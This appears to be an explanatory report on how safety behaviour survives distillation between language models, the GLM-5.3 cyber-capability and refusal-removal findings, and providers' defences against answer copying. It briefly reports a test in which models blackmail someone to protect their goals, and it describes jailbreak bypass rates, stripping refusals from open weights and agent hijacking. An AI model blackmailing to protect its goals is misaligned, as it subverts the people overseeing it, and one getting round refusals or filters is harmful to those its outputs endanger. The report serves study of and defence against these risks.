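1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written safety policy that applies to it, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
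2. The developer deletes the policy, which leaves the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
3. A separate safety classifier scores these examples, and the developer discards the bad ones.
4. The student trains on the remaining examples, so it has to learn to recall the relevant rule for itself.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested seven teachers and six students. The students learned to reason about safety, but how safe they became varied by pair, and a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also did a lot of harm to their students' general ability. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general knowledge and mathematics after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

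*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a clearer improvement in safety. When one of DeepSeek's small reasoning models trained on safety data written by a Qwen model, its score on a set of safety tests, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 percentage points. Such training can also weaken reasoning, as the Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on data from the DeepSeek model.

The students of o1-mini saw only its answers, but the missing reasoning may not be why they failed. In one *ThinkSafe* comparison, leaving the reasoning out of the safety examples made a very small Qwen model slightly safer, lowering its score from 29.6 to 27.0 percent, though it also reasoned a little worse. The filter in the third step is at least as likely an explanation. The February researchers first trained on whatever o1-mini had written, and two of their three students improved once the researchers selected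 the examples, still without any reasoning. No experiment here varied the filter, the policy and the reasoning separately, so it remains uncertain how much each contributed.

Even carefully chosen examples do not replace a student's old habits completely. Pathmanathan and Huang collected eight replies to each harmful prompt, and found that a student which had failed on a single attempt often answered safely more than half the time. They then measured how far each reply departed from what the student would have written before its safety training:

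$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, and each term compares the student's next-token probabilities after training with those before it. Unsafe replies tended to have a lower $D$, so they were closer to what the original student would have written. This suggests that the unsafe behaviour was already in the student before training and did not come from its teacher.

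The researchers used a related measurement to choose among eight replies from the student, keeping the one whose internal representation was least like the original student's. Successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 percent on average across three tests. The teacher did not pass on this improvement, since it comes from choosing among replies and requires a copy of the original student.

A copier who wanted a safe student could follow this method without using Claude or GPT, because the teachers in these experiments were open-weight models and the developer supplies the policy. So if a Chinese laboratory's model reasons well about harmful requests, that is not evidence that it learned to do so from an American model.

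### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student might also learn to refuse from data that contains no refusals. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed a similar effect with harmless preferences in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a teacher model prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, each of the teacher's answers contained between one and ten whole numbers from 0 to 999, and training on arbitrary number sequences did not have the same effect. Preferences for other animals and for trees also passed to the student, as did harmful tendencies, and the training data could also be code or written reasoning. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filtering had left some meaningful references to the traits in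 the data. This explanation is less plausible for short lists of numbers than for code or reasoning.

The effect has an important condition. Anthropic, whose fellows programme hosted the research, says that it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and a developer changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$, which makes it like owls. For a prompt $x$, this shifts the teacher's output by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ records how strongly each parameter affects each output. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes one small step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, the step is

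$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta$$

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result cannot be negative, whatever the prompt was about. Imitating the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher like owls, and usually moves it partly towards that change. If the student is a different model, its parameters play different roles, so $\Delta$ has no meaning for it and the argument fails. Even between related models, the calculation shows only that the student moves towards the teacher overall, not that every trait increases.

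### How much of a weakened refusal gets through

The owl experiment shows that a trait can pass between models, but it doesn't show how much of the trait passes. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, published in June 2026, measured this for refusals. The researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, each as both teacher and student. To weaken the teacher's refusals, they altered its internal activations while it wrote, using five different strengths. At each strength, the teacher answered the same set of harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000.

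One student trained on the answers of the normal teacher, and five others on those of the weakened ones. All of them started with their refusals intact. The researchers then put 100 harmful requests to every teacher and student, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. They defined a transfer ratio, the share of the teacher's extra compliance that shows up in the student:

$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{weakened}} - s_{\text{normal}}}{t_{\text{weakened}} - t_{\text{normal}}}$$

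In this formula, $t$ is how often a teacher complied with harmful requests, and $s$ is how often the student trained on its answers did. A ratio of 0 means that none of the weakening reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The most strongly weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92 percent of the requests, up from 4 percent. Its student complied with 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for the student of the normal teacher:

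$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} = \frac{54}{88} \approx 0.61$$

About three fifths of the damage had passed to a student that trained only on answers to harmless prompts.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher (%) | Llama student (%) | Ratio | Qwen teacher (%) | Qwen student (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Slight | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
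| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The table omits the mildest setting, where Qwen's teacher and student each complied with one more request than normal. The resulting ratio of 1 means very little because it depends on a single reply.

Qwen's students refused steadily less as their teachers did, while Llama's students kept refusing until their teacher had almost stopped, and then their refusals dropped suddenly. The researchers think that Llama's own refusal training resists the teacher's influence up to a point, but they did not examine the students' internals to check this. Llama's last ratio is also less reliable than the others, because 19 percent of the teacher's replies to the harmful requests were garbled at that setting.

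With 100 requests, the individual rates are rough estimates. The Qwen student's 60 percent could plausibly be between 50 and 69 percent. Even 50 percent is far above its counterpart's 6 percent, which is strong evidence of some transfer.

Whether the transfer was hidden is less certain. The prompts were harmless, and the researchers removed repetitive or failed answers, but a teacher that has lost its caution may still write differently about harmless things. It might add fewer warnings or agree more readily. A student could learn this visible style and apply it to harmful requests without a hidden signal. The researchers suggest repeating the test with randomly altered teachers to see whether the effect depends on refusal.

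The practical risk is greatest for someone who trains a model on the outputs of a closely related model whose refusal behaviour has been removed. Anthropic's accusations concern a different case, because Claude and Qwen did not start from the same model.

The experiment also measured only how a loss of refusals spreads. Every student could already refuse, so the results don't show whether a cautious teacher can give refusals to a student that has none. The calculation above applies to gaining refusals too. A company that distils its own assistant into the base model it came from meets the calculation's requirement of a shared starting point, but post-training changes a model far more than the small $\Delta$ the calculation assumes.

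### Refusals on political subjects

Chinese models also decline to discuss subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, or they repeat its position on them. This behaviour is useful for studying transfer because a student built on an American model does not normally show it, so if it appears, it is easier to trace to the teacher.

CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested this in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT trained the student on financial calculations, with no material about sensitive Chinese subjects.

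To separate political censorship from general caution, the company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about something comparable elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's answers had a 45-point gap between the China questions and their counterparts. Every student's gap was within one point of that of the model it started from.

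Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* gives one example. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, but the student answered that the evidence showed they existed.

Several readers of Gorlla's account objected that nobody should expect finance problems to teach a model about Tiananmen Square. Gorlla replied that he had expected the result too, but that the debate in Washington needed data. The objection is only partly right, because subliminal learning can pass traits from teacher to student through unrelated data. But the teacher and student here were unrelated models, so the theory predicts no transfer, which matches the result.

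The study's narrower limits matter more. The training set had only 220 prompts, according to a passage of CTGT's write-up that one reader quoted. The finance score Gorlla reports, 83.6 percent on a test of financial reasoning, is for a version of GPT-OSS that learned from its own corrected work, not for the student that learned from DeepSeek. He says distillation worked well on the task, but without that student's score it is hard to know how much it learned from its teacher. If it learned little finance, it would have had little opportunity to absorb anything else.

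Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not try requests that would trigger ordinary safety refusals. CTGT published its questions and code, so others can repeat the scoring. But Semafor reports that the models CTGT ships to customers do not draw on Chinese ones, so the finance model whose weights CTGT released cannot replace the student model in the study.

### A counterexample across model families

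*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports a very different result. Conmy used a Qwen model as the teacher and a small Llama base model as the student, so the two did not share a starting point. He trained the student on Qwen's answers to about 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four answers that a classifier flagged as sensitive for China.

Conmy then asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and counted how many documented facts each model actively denied. The teacher denied about 44 percent, and the student denied about 35 percent, up from 1 percent before training.

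Part of that rise may simply be because a base model that rambles rarely denies anything. But a further test suggests that the teacher's answers matter a great deal. Conmy added 660 questions about China to the training data. The student's rate rose to 48 percent when Qwen answered them, and fell to about 5 percent when a more honest Gemma model did.

The result probably differs from CTGT's largely because of the students and the amount of data. GPT-OSS had finished its post-training and already had its own way of answering political questions, which a few hundred finance examples did not change. The Llama base model had no established way of answering, so it learned to answer every kind of question from Qwen, and may also have learned how Qwen handles awkward facts. Conmy has not established the cause, and he mentions follow-up work by others which suggests that general political material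 in the training data may be responsible. If so, the trait was passed on through data that a filter for Chinese subjects did not catch.

Other traits passed between model families less predictably. Conmy tested a contrived scenario in which a model can protect its goals by blackmailing someone. A Gemma teacher chose blackmail almost every time. After training on the teacher's answers, a Qwen base model almost never did, but the rate in an Nvidia model that had already been post-trained rose from 5 to 26 percent.

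Deleting the role-playing prompts, which seemed the likely source, left the rate in Nvidia's model at 26 percent. Having another model answer those prompts reduced it to 9 percent. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the same pattern in Google's Gemini, where using a different teacher for a small set of prompts removed two unwanted traits but dropping the prompts did not. When the training data has no examples for a kind of prompt, the student extends whatever it learned from the other examples, so replacing bad answers with good ones works better than deleting them. The same probably holds for refusals, since a few dozen safety examples were enough to repair Llama in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

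### What a copy can inherit

These results support a rough division of safety behaviours by how a student could acquire them.

| How the student could acquire it | Behaviours | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| From examples in the training data | Plain refusals, reasoning about safety policies, political refusals | Often works with selected examples, but can backfire with unselected ones |
| From unrelated answers, mainly between models with a shared starting point | General tendencies, including a weakened habit of refusing | Partial, with ratios from about 0 to 0.61 in the June study |
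| Not from answers at all | External filters, identity checks, monitoring and bans | Impossible, because they are not part of the model |

The middle row has the least certain boundary. Conmy's student acquired a political tendency from an unrelated teacher, even though the training data contained no examples that his filter could recognize. A base model trained on a very broad set of Claude's answers might likewise become somewhat more cautious, even if the copier deleted every refusal. None of these experiments tested that. A test would require training a base model on a large collection of harmless answers from a teacher that refuses reliably, and measuring the student's refusals before and after training.

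A strong effect of this kind seems unlikely in the campaigns that Anthropic described. The collectors concentrated on programming and tool use, and Claude is not related to the models they were training.

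## How well released models suspected of being copies refuse misuse

Outsiders can measure how often a commercial model refuses, but they have to infer why, because they usually don't know what data it was trained on or in what order. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, is the best-documented case. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, alleges that Zhipu collected Claude's answers earlier that summer. Anthropic's own security testers have since examined how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published the results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

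### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Weak refusals matter more in a model that can do serious harm. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders, built 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The success rates are 12.2 and 13.7 percent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so these results do not show that either model is better.

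In Anthropic's own harder test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that Claude Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, completed none. In a separate session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack.

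The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the general finding. On 17 September, it assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber.

Zhipu's model is further behind Anthropic's in Zhipu's own figures. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Zhipu's ExploitBench scores as 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when Zhipu announced them. The 54.4 percent is probably so far from Anthropic's 12.2 percent because the two numbers measure different things. CAISI divides each ExploitBench task into milestones on the way to a complete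 attack, so a model can get credit for partial progress.

*GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's description of the model, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because both models share a base model. It also calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than Zhipu expected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected solutions to computer security puzzles before the release, which would make the ability less surprising.

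But Zhipu could also teach these skills without text from a teacher model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu used AI agents to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Its judgments counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

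The number of copied answers is a poor guide to this kind of ability. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Moonshot and DeepSeek than to Zhipu, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. What a laboratory trains its model to do probably matters more. The speed of Chinese progress is weak evidence of copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the gap between released models is smaller than the gap between the laboratories' best internal models.

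### Often refused, easily bypassed

As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. DonanımHaber puts its refusal rate at more than 90 percent. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless write that Zhipu released it "without meaningful safeguards". That description is too strong for how the model responds when someone openly asks for help with an attack, but it is easier to defend when someone tries to get around the refusal.

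| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Open requests for harmful help | Refused about as often as Claude | Refused at a similar rate |
| Simple bypasses in simulated cases | Worked 64% to 100% of the time | Did not work |
| Requests after refusal removal | 6% refused | Outsiders cannot do this without the weights |

Tom's Hardware reports that two bypasses succeeded 64 and 92 percent of the time. An attacker who kept trying would usually succeed even with the weaker one. If attempts were independent, two tries with it would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time.

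Fasano and colleagues say that the attacks failed against "safeguarded" Claude models, which may mean Claude with its usual external filters. If so, the test compared GLM-5.3 alone with Claude and its filters together. Claude's refusal training may be much better than GLM-5.3's, or the filters may have stopped attacks that would have worked on Claude alone. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on Claude with the filters switched off, or on GLM-5.3 with filters of similar quality.

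A student model with no refusal training would not turn down nine out of ten harmful requests. Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, and the model's high refusal rate is consistent with that. The training may have concentrated on openly harmful requests and included too few disguised ones, which would explain why the refusals are easy to bypass.

### After refusal removal

After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals, the model declined only 6 percent of harmful requests, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash declined 14 percent. Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, so an attacker could remove the refusals without making the model much less capable.

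Press accounts disagree on two details. DonanımHaber reports a refusal rate of 3 percent after the alteration, which may come from a different test or a different version. It also reports that altering GLM-5.3 itself cost about $4,400 in computing, while Tom's Hardware gives that figure for Flash. This is a small sum for a criminal group, and a practised team might spend less, since Anthropic's researchers had no previous experience with the technique. Many users would not need to spend anything, because people are already sharing altered versions of GLM-5.3 online.

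Tom's Hardware objects that running such a model is expensive. The full GLM-5.3 needs hardware that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, which would put off a hobbyist. But the estimate seems to be for machines working on one task at a time. They can usually handle many at once, which lowers the cost of each token.

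The smaller model, Flash, also weakens the objection about cost. Given public information about two known flaws, it built a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic calculated that this would cost $20.40 at Zhipu's access prices. The high cost of the full model is therefore an obstacle mainly to people who need its full ability and have little money.

### What Zhipu did before the release

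When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it planned to give different groups of users different levels of access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted partners took part in the safety evaluation.

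A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. The remark appears in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which also lists the protections that Zhipu says it added:

- systems that screen risky requests
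- monitoring of the model's work
- training to reject malicious tasks

The weights that people download include only the training. Axios reported that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people used the model after its release.

Zhipu released Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model with very few conditions. A stricter licence might discourage misuse by a company with a reputation to protect, but it would not stop a criminal.

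Two weeks is also a short head start for people who defend computer systems. Before similarly capable models became widely available, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the open release of GLM-5.3 helps defenders too. It also reaches those whom Anthropic did not select.

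A provider that runs its own model has more ways to stop misuse. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to detect misuse by monitoring Claude's internal activity while it writes, and to block traffic it identifies as malicious. Anthropic admitted that this would interfere with some legitimate security research.

These controls also fail sometimes. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic described extortionists who stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The provider of a hosted model can still act after such a failure, and Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report. Zhipu, by contrast, cannot withdraw a model file that someone has already downloaded.

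### Other models under suspicion

GLM-5.2 was suspected of being a copy before its successor was. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

The dates make Anthropic's allegations much more relevant to GLM-5.3 than to GLM-5.2. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges covers 17 days in June and July. Zhipu could have used few of those answers to train GLM-5.2, but all of them came early enough to train GLM-5.3, which it released in August. Zhipu could also have collected other answers earlier, so the dates don't rule out that GLM-5.2 was trained on some.

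CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and called its safeguards "mixed". The model helped develop cyberattacks when it worked as an agent, carrying out many steps on its own. It also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. But it seemed better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested at resisting jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads.

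These differences are hard to explain by copying alone. Both Anthropic and the US government accuse Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, of distillation, yet the model may resist misuse better than its Chinese competitors. Those competitors may have copied more, or Zhipu may have put more work into refusal training. CAISI's test can't show which explanation is right, because it measures only the finished models.

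CAISI's results for Kimi K3 measure its ability. The model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The higher score does not show whether K3 is more or less likely to refuse misuse.

Alibaba's Qwen models can be roughly compared with models from companies that Anthropic does not accuse of copying. In the laboratory experiments on distillation, Qwen models refused most harmful requests before the researchers trained them any further. Compared with Llama models, they gave harmful answers less often in the February experiment with o1-mini's refusals, slightly more often in the June study of weakened refusals, and more often on two of the four test collections in the September study of prompt templates. The models differ in size and age, so small differences mean little. The Qwen models in the February and June experiments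 are also older than Qwen 3.5, the earliest version that Anthropic says Claude's answers helped to train. The results therefore show that Alibaba could already train models that refuse, but not how later copying affected those refusals.

### Refusal removal in models from Meta and Google

Removing refusals also works on models from companies outside the dispute. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of open-weight models from large American companies. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the Financial Times article, reports that journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests for dangerous and criminal material.

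Removing refusals from models is a widespread practice. The creator of one program for doing this said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. Those are his own figures, and one person may download many models. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The times and costs don't show that GLM-5.3's refusals are harder to remove than Llama's. The journalists used a finished program on an older, smaller model, while Anthropic's team was learning the technique, and its $4,400 cost may include failed attempts.

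Google called refusal removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Testing a model's abilities makes sense when anyone can remove its refusals.

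OpenAI took another approach with its open-weight GPT-OSS models and left dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals cannot expose facts it never learned. But Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned that such a model could be "naive" and fail to recognize malicious use. The approach is also harder to apply to cyberattacks because they rely on programming skills that the developer wants the model to have.

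### Separating the causes

Four causes could leave a released model with weak safeguards, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | How it weakens safeguards | Evidence from GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Copied answers contain few refusals and can weaken those the student already has | Inconclusive. The released model refuses often, so Zhipu avoided or repaired most of any such damage |
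| The developer's choices | The developer does too little refusal training or testing, or releases the model too soon | Easy bypasses suggest that the refusal training was too narrow |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can alter the model | Strong. Refusals fell to 6% after removal |
| Missing external filters | Nothing outside the model catches a request that gets past its refusals | Plausible. Bypasses failed against safeguarded Claude models, but no published test isolates the filters' share |

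The 6 percent figure is the most alarming of Anthropic's results, but it is also the least informative about copying, because the same thing happens to Llama and Gemma and would presumably happen to Claude if Anthropic published its weights. CAISI makes the general point in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

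Downloadable weights and missing filters often occur together, but they are separate problems. A company can offer a closed model without filters. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 can put good filters around it, and its customers will then face much the same obstacles as users of Claude.

The bypass results are better evidence about Zhipu's choices, because they concern the model as Zhipu released it. Distillation could still have contributed to them. If training on copied answers weakened the model's refusals, a short round of refusal training at the end might have restored them for obvious requests but not for disguised ones. A laboratory that never copied anything could produce the same pattern by doing too little of this final training.

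The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, only four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Abilities that companies first offer behind strict controls may therefore soon be available without the same safeguards, even if open-weight developers build them without copying other models.

### A comparison that would isolate distillation

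To measure what distillation contributes, a researcher would have to vary only the source of the answers. One design starts with several copies of a single base model that have all had the same basic training in following instructions. Half of the copies then train on a teacher's answers to a fixed set of programming and reasoning prompts. The other half train on correct answers to the same prompts from another source, such as the model's own successful attempts. Some copies in each half then receive identical refusal training, and the rest receive none. The researcher tests all of them without external filters.

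Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The effect of distillation before refusal training is

$$E_{\text{before}} = c_{\text{teacher, untrained}} - c_{\text{own, untrained}}$$

and the effect that remains after refusal training is

$$E_{\text{after}} = c_{\text{teacher, trained}} - c_{\text{own, trained}}$$

The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Source of the answers | No refusal training | Refusal training, outcome A | Refusal training, outcome B |
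|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own attempts | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Teacher | 80% | 6% | 25% |
| Effect of distillation | 10 points | 1 point | 20 points |

In outcome A, distillation does some harm, but ordinary refusal training almost completely repairs it. If a copied model then had weak refusals, the main cause would be its developer's neglect. In outcome B, the same training works much less well on the student that learned from the teacher, and the companies' warnings about distillation would be largely right.

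The researcher would have to repeat the test with jailbreaks, since GLM-5.3 looked safe until someone tried to get around its refusals. The researcher should also record refusals separately from the quality of the answers, because a student that learned from a strong teacher may give more useful answers to harmful requests without complying more often.

Kaunismaa and colleagues made part of this comparison when they trained one student on Claude's answers and another on the student model's own answers. But they measured dangerous ability, and deliberately started with students that no longer refused. Budathoki and colleagues measured refusals after distillation, but varied the format of the prompts rather than whether the answers came from a teacher. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 cannot provide the missing comparison, because they start with a fully trained model.

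Zhipu could run the comparison on GLM-5.3, since it has the base model and knows where each training example came from. Outsiders could make a more limited comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model. Giving both models the same harmful requests and bypasses would show whether Zhipu's newer post-training strengthened or weakened refusals. It would not show how much of the change came from Claude's answers, because Zhipu also changed its reinforcement learning and safety training between the two models.

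## How developers try to prevent copying, and what it costs

A provider can't control how a copier trains or tests a student model, so it has to act while the copier is still collecting answers. Anthropic considers no single safeguard sufficient, and both it and OpenAI use several in succession, from when someone opens an account to when the model is writing its answer.

### Identity checks and bans

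Anthropic asks for proof of identity only when an account shows signs of abuse, so most customers never have to provide it. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, according to The Tribune. Such checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they do not establish who will use an account after it passes, and they do not stop someone from using a key stolen from a customer who has already passed.

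Banned operators can also return quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It was reselling access rather than copying the model, but copiers buy from the same kind of reseller.

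Some bans are mistaken. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of them, or 3 percent. These figures cover bans for every reason and predate the campaigns described here. They are also a poor estimate of the error rate, because many people who lose an account unfairly never appeal.

### Detection across accounts

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and ban them together, since a reseller can easily replace a single account. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists some of the signals: repeated requests, similar wording, shared payment methods and the rate of requests. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* adds prompts that closely match what a developer would need for training.

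Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer. The number could be high because detection is good or because replacement accounts are cheap, so the speed of each ban is more informative. Anthropic says it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins.

Banning accounts faster makes copying more expensive, though not impossible. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. At that rate, an account banned after two hours would yield about 70 exchanges. If a replacement cost one dollar (an invented price), each exchange would cost 1.4 cents in lost accounts, compared with about 0.1 cents if accounts lasted a day.

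Detection of this kind works poorly against campaigns that spread a few requests over many accounts, as OpenAI's operators did in July. It also requires the provider to keep records, but some business customers use services that promise not to retain what they send, usually because the material is confidential. The platform for life scientists used one of these services to hide its traffic. Anthropic now thinks providers must retain some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely, so customers who want those abilities may have to give up some privacy.

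### Filters for extraction attempts

The next obstacle is an external filter that screens for attempts to make the model reveal its protected reasoning. Anthropic's filter has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why a system that guards against harmful answers benefits from two stages. A filter that read both sides of each conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it increased computing costs by 50 percent. Anthropic therefore put a less expensive filter in front of a more accurate one. The first filter screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to the second. The system can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms from the first filter because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

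Suppose the cheap filter adds 2 percent to the cost of every exchange and flags one in twenty, and the expensive filter adds 50 percent to the cost of those. The average extra cost is then

$$2\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 4.5\%$$

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* attributes this rate to Anthropic's "safety system", but The Tribune more specifically attributes it to the two-stage filter. The figure therefore covers the filter's mistakes, but not wrongful bans or customers whose software stops working for other reasons.

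Neither account specifies what the rate is a share of, but it usually means the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks. Under that definition, most blocked requests could still be innocent if extraction attempts are rare. The table shows this for 10 million requests, assuming the filter catches 95 percent of attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of everything else.

| Share of requests that are extraction attempts (invented) | Attempts blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are legitimate |
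|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | About 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 9% |

If Anthropic instead means the share of blocked requests that are legitimate, fewer than one blocked customer in a thousand has cause to complain.

KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, which makes sense against a copier who can tolerate a 1 percent success rate as long as failures are cheap. KultureGeek points out that a customer flagged by mistake may find the charge hard to accept.

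Anthropic had internal and external testers attack the filters, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It describes the filters as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", but this is hard to assess without success rates for both.

### Reasoning summaries

A copier who gets past these obstacles and asks ordinary questions gets an answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. Summarizing hides the exact reasoning in every ordinary exchange, including those a reseller records. It doesn't stop a student model from learning, and in OpenAI's internal study, the student trained on summaries sometimes did better than the one trained on the exact reasoning.

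O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding a model's reasoning from customers, who pay for it and need it to supervise AI agents. An agent that works alone for many steps can go wrong long before it does anything visible, and the first sign is often in its reasoning. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not a completely reliable guide to what a model is doing, but argues that hiding it lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices.

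Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning to prevent copying has a serious drawback, because it weakens their ability to spot the model's mistakes. A summary might include an agent's change of plan but omit the step where it misread an instruction. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but it usually knows much less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

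### Tying reasoning to its conversation

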